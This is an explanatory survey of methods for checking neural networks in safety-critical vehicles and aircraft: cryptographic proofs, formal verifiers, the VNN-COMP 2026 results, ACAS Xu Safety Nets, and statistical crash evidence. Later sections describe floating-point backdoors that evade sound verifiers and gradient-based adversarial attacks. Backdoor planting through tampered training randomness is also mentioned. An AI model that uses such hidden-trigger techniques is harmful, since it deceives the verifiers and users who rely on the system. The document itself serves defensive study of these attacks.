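At Kaizen's speed, a training run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a much faster system, zkDL, which takes less than a second per step for a different network with 10 million weights. According to the same paper, proofs of training reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

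Proofs of differentially private training could show whether a developer's code matches its privacy claim. A proof that covered the sampling method would reveal if a developer shuffled the data but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

A proof of training, like a provenance record, would not show whether the training data was poisoned. The proof also has to cover how the random numbers were chosen, or a trainer could tamper with them to plant a backdoor, as in the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues.

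Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs, without proving the training steps. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test data, and the developer proves the model's score on that data. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot tune them to the test. Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

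### Rounded models and weak test sets

The proof covers the model after rounding, which may behave differently from the original. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The effect on practical tasks can be smaller. Rounded versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of their originals on a test of general knowledge. Developers should therefore test the rounded version separately, as they would the polynomial version for encrypted inference, and deploy that version in the car, because the proof does not cover the original.

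A proved score also reflects any faults in the test set, such as missing labels or the exclusion of heavily occluded pedestrians. Letting the auditor choose the images helps only if the auditor has enough labelled examples of dangerous scenes.

A proof of inference covers one image at a time, whereas formal verification covers a network's behaviour over many inputs. A proof of inference also does not show that the image came from the car's camera.

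### Flaws in proof systems

In the sumcheck protocol, the verifier sends random challenges as the proof proceeds. Most systems remove this exchange with the Fiat-Shamir transform, in which the prover calculates each challenge by hashing its earlier messages. Changing a message changes the challenge, so a dishonest prover should not be able to tailor its messages to the challenge.

However, a cheating prover can try many messages in private. An error probability of one in two billion is small for a single Freivalds check, but it would not be enough here because a computer can make two billion attempts. Solberg puts Sable's error probability at 2⁻¹⁰³.

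The usual security proof assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, but a real hash function is a fixed program. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) exploited this difference to break a standard protocol based on GKR, which checks a computation layer by layer. They designed a computation that includes the hash function itself and can therefore work out the challenge in advance, so that the verifier accepts a false result.

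The attack matters here because, according to Xia and colleagues, most provers for large models use GKR or sumcheck. But an ordinary neural network does not calculate the hash of its own proof, so an attacker would have to disguise that computation as part of the model. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the situation "highly contrived" and does not expect the attack to break real systems. *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, is more cautious and warns that idealised hash functions can create confidence in insecure schemes. A sensible precaution is for the verifier to derive the equations from the published architecture instead of accepting the prover's version.

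Programming mistakes are a more ordinary danger. For example, if a developer leaves the statement being proved out of the hash, a dishonest prover can change the statement without changing the challenges. Proof assistants, programs that check mathematical arguments, can rule out some errors. FlashProve's developers used one called Lean to check their protocol, but only tested the code that runs it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also reports Lean proofs, which depend on stated cryptographic assumptions.

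### Checking a sample instead

An auditor who may see the weights can check inference by re-running some requests. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, re-running 459 random ones gives a 99% chance of including at least one that the cheaper model handled. The auditor has to allow for small differences, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware or in different batches. A provider could hide a small change to the model within that allowance.

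If the weights are secret, the auditor can ask for proofs of only some layers. Wang shows that checking a random half of the layers catches a change to any one layer at least half the time. Five independent checks would catch a persistent change about 97% of the time. The auditor must choose the layers after the provider has committed to all the intermediate values, or the provider could cheat in the layers that won't be checked.

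*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals the values and weights along a few random paths through the network.

| Llama-2-7B | Full proof with zkLLM | Random paths |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 388.3 s | About 6 ms |
| Data sent | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Checking time | 2.36 s | 12 ms |

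Checking random paths gives weaker evidence because it can miss errors elsewhere in the network. Each check also reveals some of the weights.

Spot checks, like the test images in encrypted inference, can catch repeated cheating but may miss a single wrong answer. A regulator could therefore combine random checks in normal service with full proofs for the images recorded before a crash. The carmaker would have to keep those images and the exact weights that processed them.

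## Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification shows that a network meets a stated condition for every input in a chosen set, including inputs that nobody has tested, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of a single answer covers only that answer. Researchers have verified small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A pedestrian detector is much harder to verify, partly because it is larger and partly because nobody can state the condition it should meet.

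### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a set *D* of inputs and a property *P* of the outputs. The verifier checks whether *f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *D* and reports that the property holds, that it fails or that the result is unknown. If the property fails, most tools return a counterexample, which is an input in *D* whose output violates *P*.

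The property most commonly verified for image classifiers is local robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a classifier as locally robust at a given image if it assigns the same class to that image and every input within a distance ε of it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Testing every combination of changes is impossible, because a colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and three options for each give about 10³⁸⁷⁰ versions.

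Besides soundness, engineers want completeness, which means that the verifier proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

The network *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, satisfies the property *y* ≤ 1.5. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so *y* is the absolute value of *x*, which never exceeds 1. A verifier needs a procedure that also works when the answer is not obvious.

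The simplest procedure tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can reach. Both ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require *x* to equal both 1 and −1.

Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−*x*) is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

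Linear relaxation proves that *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) is at most 1 for *x* between −1 and 1, without splitting into cases. It bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines. On this range, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, the line joining its end points, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (−*x* + 1)/2. Adding the two upper bounds cancels *x* and gives *y* ≤ 1.

Relaxation alone cannot always prove a true property. For example, *z* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5 on the same range, so the property *z* ≤ 0.6 holds. An upper bound on *z* needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second, such as α(*x* − 0.5) for any slope α from 0 to 1. The best slope, 0.5, gives only *z* ≤ 0.75. If the range is split at zero, *z* is 0 for negative inputs. For positive inputs, the first ReLU equals *x*, and a slope of 1 gives *z* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the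 proof.

### SMT solving and Reluplex

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. To verify a network, engineers give the solver the network's equations, the allowed inputs and the negation of the property they want to prove. If no solution exists, the property holds.

A solver can handle a network's weighted sums easily, but each ReLU adds a choice between two cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these choices make the number of cases grow exponentially. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

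*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that puts off these choices for as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. On the first example, with the opposite property *y* > 1.5, it could proceed like this:

1. The solver finds values that satisfy the linear constraints but lets a ReLU's output disagree with its input. It might start with *x* = 0 and outputs of 1 and 0.6, which add up to 1.6.
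2. It repairs one ReLU at a time. Setting *x* to 1 makes the first output correct, but the second should now be 0.
3. Correcting the second output lowers *y* to 1, which violates *y* > 1.5, so the solver tries other repairs.
4. If repairs keep failing, it splits one ReLU into its two cases. Neither case has a solution here, so the original property holds.

*DeepSafe* (2017) notes that this approach often lets the solver ignore many of the ReLUs. In the worst case, the solver still has to split them all. Szász and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time on the hardest examples.

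### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Most leading verifiers now start from linear relaxation. They pass the bounding lines through the network layer by layer, mostly by matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known of these tools, α,β-CROWN. The α stands for adjustable slopes like the one in the second example, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

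If the bounds do not prove the property, the tool splits a neuron into its two cases and calculates new bounds for each. It repeats this for every case that remains open. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The β stands for extra variables that carry the condition from each split, such as *x* ≥ 0, into the bound calculation. The tool can close a case as soon as the bounds prove the property, so it usually examines far fewer cases than the worst-case number.

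SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, gives some idea of how much branch-and-bound adds. It searches for a counterexample and then tries relaxation, without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN, which uses branch-and-bound, proved 1,982. Splitting does not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU.

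### VNN-COMP 2026

The annual competition compares tools on rented machines of equal price. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, and each problem had its own time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got none for an unfinished problem. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

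| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had also come first the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the language model Opus 4.8.

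Penalties decided some results, including one on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems but scored 0 because 86 penalties reduced its total to −3,270 points. Some of these penalties were for answers that lacked a valid counterexample, so not all were for false claims about the network.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they cannot check a proof this way. They reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 problems in a benchmark of vision transformers (image models with the same basic design as language models), while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. It may be especially good at this kind of network, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.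 The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

The 2026 competition also changed how it treats rounding. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the input limits. Suppose the property for the two-neuron network is *y* ≤ 1.00001, which is true. A tool could submit *x* = 1.00005, slightly outside the allowed range, and get credit for disproving it. The new rules require the input to lie exactly within the range, and the organisers run the network on that input using a fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the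 property.

Two tools can therefore both get points for opposite answers. In a second track, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples on the same 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. These add up to 51, so the tools must have given opposite answers on at least one problem, yet neither lost points. The tolerance rule would explain this. For an engineer, such opposite answers mean that the network is too close to the limit for the property to be useful evidence.

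### Network size and difficulty

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and the other networks classify images.

| Benchmark | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
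| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, yet the tool solved every problem on it, though there were only 18 and some allowed only one pixel to change. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which also depends on the type of network and how much the input may vary.

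The transformers were harder to verify even though the benchmark's designers had cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one, and the perturbation was only 1/255. These networks classified only 60–62% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. The designers excluded problems that a basic method could prove, so the unsolved share overstates the difficulty of a typical image.

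Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this can reduce accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition report classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%, meaning that the answer was correct and provably unchanged for changes of up to 2/255. The tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% of images correctly, with 35.5% certified. Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an image, can give robustness guarantees for larger networks, but these guarantees hold only with high probability.

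The benchmark closest to the pedestrian detector uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after a small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems. The benchmark's description sets no limit on how far the box may move. The property also allows false detections elsewhere in the image, which could make a vehicle brake when the road is empty.

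### ACAS Xu and its first proofs

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. TCAS II often gives false alarms, so the aviation industry has developed a successor, ACAS X, which has a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. The designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table.

The table is too large for a current flight computer, which may have 512 megabytes of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the raw version at hundreds of gigabytes. A table for horizontal manoeuvres still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being reduced by a factor of about 180. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

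The early ACAS Xu prototype used 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs that score the possible turns. *Reluplex* defines ten properties for these networks. One such property might state that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure means that in some encounter the network gives an answer that the engineers had ruled out. It does not mean that two aircraft would collide, because the collision-avoidance system updates its advice about once a second.

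Even if all ten properties held, they would not cover most encounters. Christensen and colleagues describe several attempts to prove more. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal and VCAS for vertical manoeuvres, avoid collisions when the network's advice and the aircraft's movement affect each other over time. A 2023 comparison found no available tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

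In 2021, Damour and colleagues divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove for each box that a network's advice was consistent with the full table's. The two agreed in about 95% of cases, and the system stored the table's entries for the rest. The proofs covered every point inside a box, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and for encounters already at their closest point.

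### Safety Nets

The 2026 study applies the same idea to HCAS and VCAS. A Safety Net combines a network with a list of its mistakes:

1. Engineers train the network on every grid point in the table.
2. They run the network on every grid point and compare its advice with the table.
3. They store each point where the two differ, along with the correct advice.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the stored list. It uses the network's answer only if the point is not there.

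Training and testing on the same data is valid here because the table is the complete specification and the network is meant to memorise it. Normally this would invalidate a result, because a model can memorise its training examples without learning to handle new ones. If the network reproduces the table poorly, the only effect is a longer list.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
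| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

At these agreement rates, HCAS needs about 7,500 corrections and VCAS about 814,000. With these corrections, the combined system matches the table at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of the European regulator's objectives for machine learning. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation.

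The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a 4-gigabyte table for ACAS X, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain array with one byte of advice for each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net. They estimate that a more compact format would cut the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. The network may be more useful for the real ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion grid points in each part of the table, but they did not build a Safety Net of that size.

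The guarantee applies only at the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, or about one every 9 degrees. If the aircraft is 4 degrees off a grid point, the system gives the advice for that point, but the proof does not show that this advice suits the actual position. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, so the Safety Net may not match them between grid points. Damour and colleagues' boxes did cover the space between points.

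Verification also shows only that the Safety Net agrees with the table, so if the table gives bad advice, the Safety Net reproduces it. HCAS assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the standards for the real system cover speeds up to 600 knots.

### The verified network and the deployed network

Verifiers usually treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers. Processors use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round most results, and the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images the processor handles at once.

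Sound verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their bounds are for the answer that exact arithmetic would give. Szász and colleagues proved that these bounds can miss the answer that a real processor gives. To show how an attacker could exploit this gap, they took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like the one above. The results of these sums reveal the precision or order of the calculation, and a backdoor switches the network to wrong answers depending on those results.

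One of the backdoored networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when a GPU processed them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the same GPU and software processed them one at a time. A team might well test a pedestrian detector in batches to save time, while the car processes each image as it arrives.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. For each backdoor, the table shows how many configurations detected it every time.

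| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that detected it | Active in a tested environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A precision other than the verifier's | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of additions, easiest version | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 | No |

Six configurations missed the harder version, which changed with the batch size. Three of them were configurations of β-CROWN, which is part of the tool that won VNN-COMP. The hardest version never activated in any of the eight environments tested, so it is more of a theoretical threat.

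An attacker has to build such a network on purpose. In an ordinary network, rounding mostly matters for inputs close to the boundary between two answers. But a company that buys a detector from an untrusted supplier cannot rely on a standard robustness proof or input-output tests to exclude a backdoor. The Safety Nets study avoided part of this problem by running its networks on a workstation instead of reasoning about them. The aircraft's own processor may round differently, so engineers would have to repeat the comparison on it.

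Szász and colleagues suggest two directions but do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. One direction is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step. Addition is then exact unless a number grows too large, so the order of the terms does not matter, and the rounding error in multiplication has a known limit. The whole-number models that developers prepare for zero-knowledge proofs have the same advantage.

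The other approach is to fix every detail of the deployed calculation and make the verifier use the same order of operations, precision and rounding. Bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network. The proof stops applying if someone updates the library or changes the batch size, so the signed release would have to record the library version and batch size. *TAO* (2025) notes that software with reproducible results is available but runs slower and takes more engineering effort.

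Engineers can also verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems written in C and evaluates eight general software verifiers on them. The largest network in these problems has 170,000 weights, compared with 138 million in VGG16.

### No specification for a pedestrian

Engineers can describe a dangerous encounter for ACAS Xu with distances, angles and speeds. To specify the detector's task the same way, they would need a formula that separates every image of a pedestrian from every other image. They have no such formula, and if they did, they could use it instead of the detector. They also can't use a table like the one behind the Safety Nets, because even tiny images have too many possible combinations of pixel values to list.

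Local robustness substitutes for the missing specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls such conditions "properties" rather than "specifications". Suppose a developer proves that no pixel change of up to 1/255 removes any of the detector's correct detections in the 500 validation images. This would be useful evidence that the detector resists attackers who make tiny changes to pixels. It would not cover streets that don't appear in those images or pedestrians the detector already misses. A verifier could also prove that the detector misses a particular person under every small change to the image.

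Small pixel changes also have little in common with the changes a car encounters. If a pedestrian takes one step or a cloud covers the sun, many pixels change by much more than 1/255. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movement, which is more realistic, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car travelling at 45 miles per hour and taking ten images a second moves about 2 metres between images.

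Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate camera images of a vehicle from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. The network under test estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the true value. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12. This property is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to fog if the generator never learned to produce images of vehicles in fog.

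Formal verification works best on components with a few inputs that have a physical meaning. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties require the prediction to stay within a certain range for given sensor readings, and seven tools solved all 62 problems. In a car, engineers could verify the part that decides when to brake, because its inputs are positions and speeds. The Tempe car suppressed braking for one second, so it would have violated a rule that braking must start within half a second of recognising a danger, but this rule would not have revealed that the software was slow to recognise the danger.

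## Testing and statistical evidence

A person can look at the camera footage and judge whether the car should have braked, so testers do not need a mathematical definition of a pedestrian. But they have to run enough tests to show that failures are rare, and the tests have to resemble the conditions the car will meet.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a braking system passes *n* independent tests, each with the same probability *p* of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

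The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show a failure rate below aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system that just met this target would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of the hours needed.

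### Attempts to shorten the test

Also in 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examined several ways to get the evidence sooner. At their target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system rarely receives an input. If a system received one input a day and each took a tenth of a second to test, it would need 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software and a pedestrian detector that processes ten images a second both receive at least ten inputs a second, so at the same test speed neither could be tested faster than real time.

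Engineers also fix the faults they find, and a reliability growth model estimates the current failure rate from the trend in failures. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

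Redundancy can reduce failures, but by less than independent errors would imply, because some inputs are hard for every version of a program, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. If two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 1% of the time. Suppose instead that each detector misses 2% of the clearly visible pedestrians, who make up 90% of the total, and 82% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but both miss the same pedestrian 6.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent within each group. Measuring how often two versions fail together takes as long as testing one very reliable system.

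These arguments do not set one limit for all software. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that readers had wrongly credited them with fixed numerical limits. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the test results were correct.

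### Adding evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis combines test results with a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before testing. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper showed that an engineer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds of another *t* failure-free hours. Much stronger claims need a strong prior, and engineers can rarely justify a complete one.

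Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Engineers might state only that they are 90% confident that the software has no dangerous faults. The method then spreads the other 10% over possible failure rates in the least favourable way. If θ is the initial confidence and *x* is the failure rate of faulty software, the chance of a failure in the hour after *n* clean hours is approximately

(1 − θ) · *x* · e^(−*nx*) / (θ + (1 − θ) · e^(−*nx*))

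The worst value of *x* is close to 1/*n*, where failures are frequent enough to matter but may not appear during the test. The table shows how many failure-free hours would reduce this chance to one in a billion.

| Confidence before testing that the software has no dangerous faults | Hours without failure needed |
|---|---|
| No relevant knowledge | 1 billion |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |

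A hundred machines could complete 3.7 million hours in a little over four years. The evidence for the 99% is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a development method that has succeeded in all *n* previous projects a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again. Ten successes give 92%, and 98 give 99%. Few companies have such a record, and those that do would also have to show that all 98 products were as reliable as required.

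Engineers cannot claim perfection for a pedestrian detector that is known to miss people. That claim could be reasonable for a simple guard around the detector, such as a short program that brakes when radar detects an object ahead. Engineers can also use the conservative method with confidence in a low but nonzero failure rate, but they would still need evidence for that confidence.

### Crash records of a driverless fleet

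Road vehicles have an easier target if the aim is only to match human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive about 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock, of the US research organisation RAND, popularised this kind of estimate in 2016, when no driverless fleet had driven nearly that far.

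Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has now reached that distance. Waymo says its cars had driven over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers the first 56.7 million. Its human benchmarks come from state mileage data and police-reported crashes, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo supplied its own mileage, and its crash data came from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator.

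Two other comparisons use different data. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared Waymo with human drivers in the same places and period. An insurance study, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), used liability claims. The peer-reviewed study's results are as reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

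| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries; 92% fewer pedestrian crashes |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims, all human-driven cars | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance claims, newer human-driven cars | 25.3 million | 90% fewer injury claims |
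| Waymo's latest figures | Over 270 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The comparison with newer cars matters because part of Waymo's advantage might otherwise come from modern brakes and driver-assistance systems. It made little difference.

Results vary by city. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable to the police.

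Serious crashes are already rare enough that the counts are small. Waymo reports 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Over 270 million miles, that is about three crashes, compared with an expected 57 at the human rate. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be an 84% reduction, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

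The record is still too short to judge the rate of fatal crashes. At the national human rate, 270 million miles would include only three or four. Even zero fatal crashes would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, at the bottom of the human range. Rare hazards, such as a child running out at night, are even harder to assess. The record also comes from whole vehicles with several kinds of sensor, driving on what Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads, so it is not evidence for another company's car or for a camera-based detector on its own.

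### Assumptions that learned components break

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody could convert a result for one environment into a result for another. A thousand failure-free tests on dry German streets therefore put no bound on the failure rate in snow.

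The tests also have to be independent. If a camera takes 30 images of each pedestrian, 30,000 images without a miss contain only 1,000 people. The upper bound on the share of people missed is then closer to 3/1,000 than to 3/30,000, and it is even weaker if many of those people appear in the same street on the same afternoon.

The rule also assumes that the model doesn't change, but retraining to correct one fault can introduce a worse one. Waymo's 270 million miles combine many software versions, so they are better evidence about the company's whole process than about the version now on the road.

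Finally, the rule assumes that nobody is choosing inputs maliciously. An attacker needs only one input that causes a failure, even if that input would almost never occur by chance.

### From a miss rate to a hazard

Even an accurate average may be a poor measure of safety. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) starts with a hazard and derives the performance that a learned component needs. His example is a system that warns an aircraft's crew of "no entry" signs while they taxi. Since the crew should also be looking out for the signs, losing the warning counts as a minor failure. The safety analysis allows the learned component to fail to report a sign at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

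The component examines 12 images in a row and reports a sign if enough of them contain a detection. Suppose the threshold is six, and the network misses the sign in 9.9% of images, like the pedestrian detector's miss rate. If the misses are independent, the component fails about once in 21,000 signs, which is better than the target even with two signs per flight. If the misses always come together, because low sun hides the sign in all 12 images, it fails about once in ten signs, even though the average miss rate per image is the same.

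A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so its errors are systematic. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of all inputs that produce a wrong answer. A score on test images estimates this probability only if the images occur with the same relative frequency in the test set as in service. The score also counts missing a person on the pavement the same as missing one in front of the car. Engineers therefore need separate miss rates for the scenes that could lead to harm, counted per encounter instead of per image.

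### Testing with an attacker

Adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the model fail. Random tests are a poor substitute, as a simplified detector shows. Suppose its score for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel up or down at random by one step of brightness (1/255) typically changes the score by about 0.004, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction for each pixel that lowers the score, which reduces it by about 0.39, or 100 times as much.

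A real network's gradient shows which direction to change each pixel's value, even though the network is not a simple sum. The single-step attack that raised the detector's miss rate to 35.6% uses the gradient once. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

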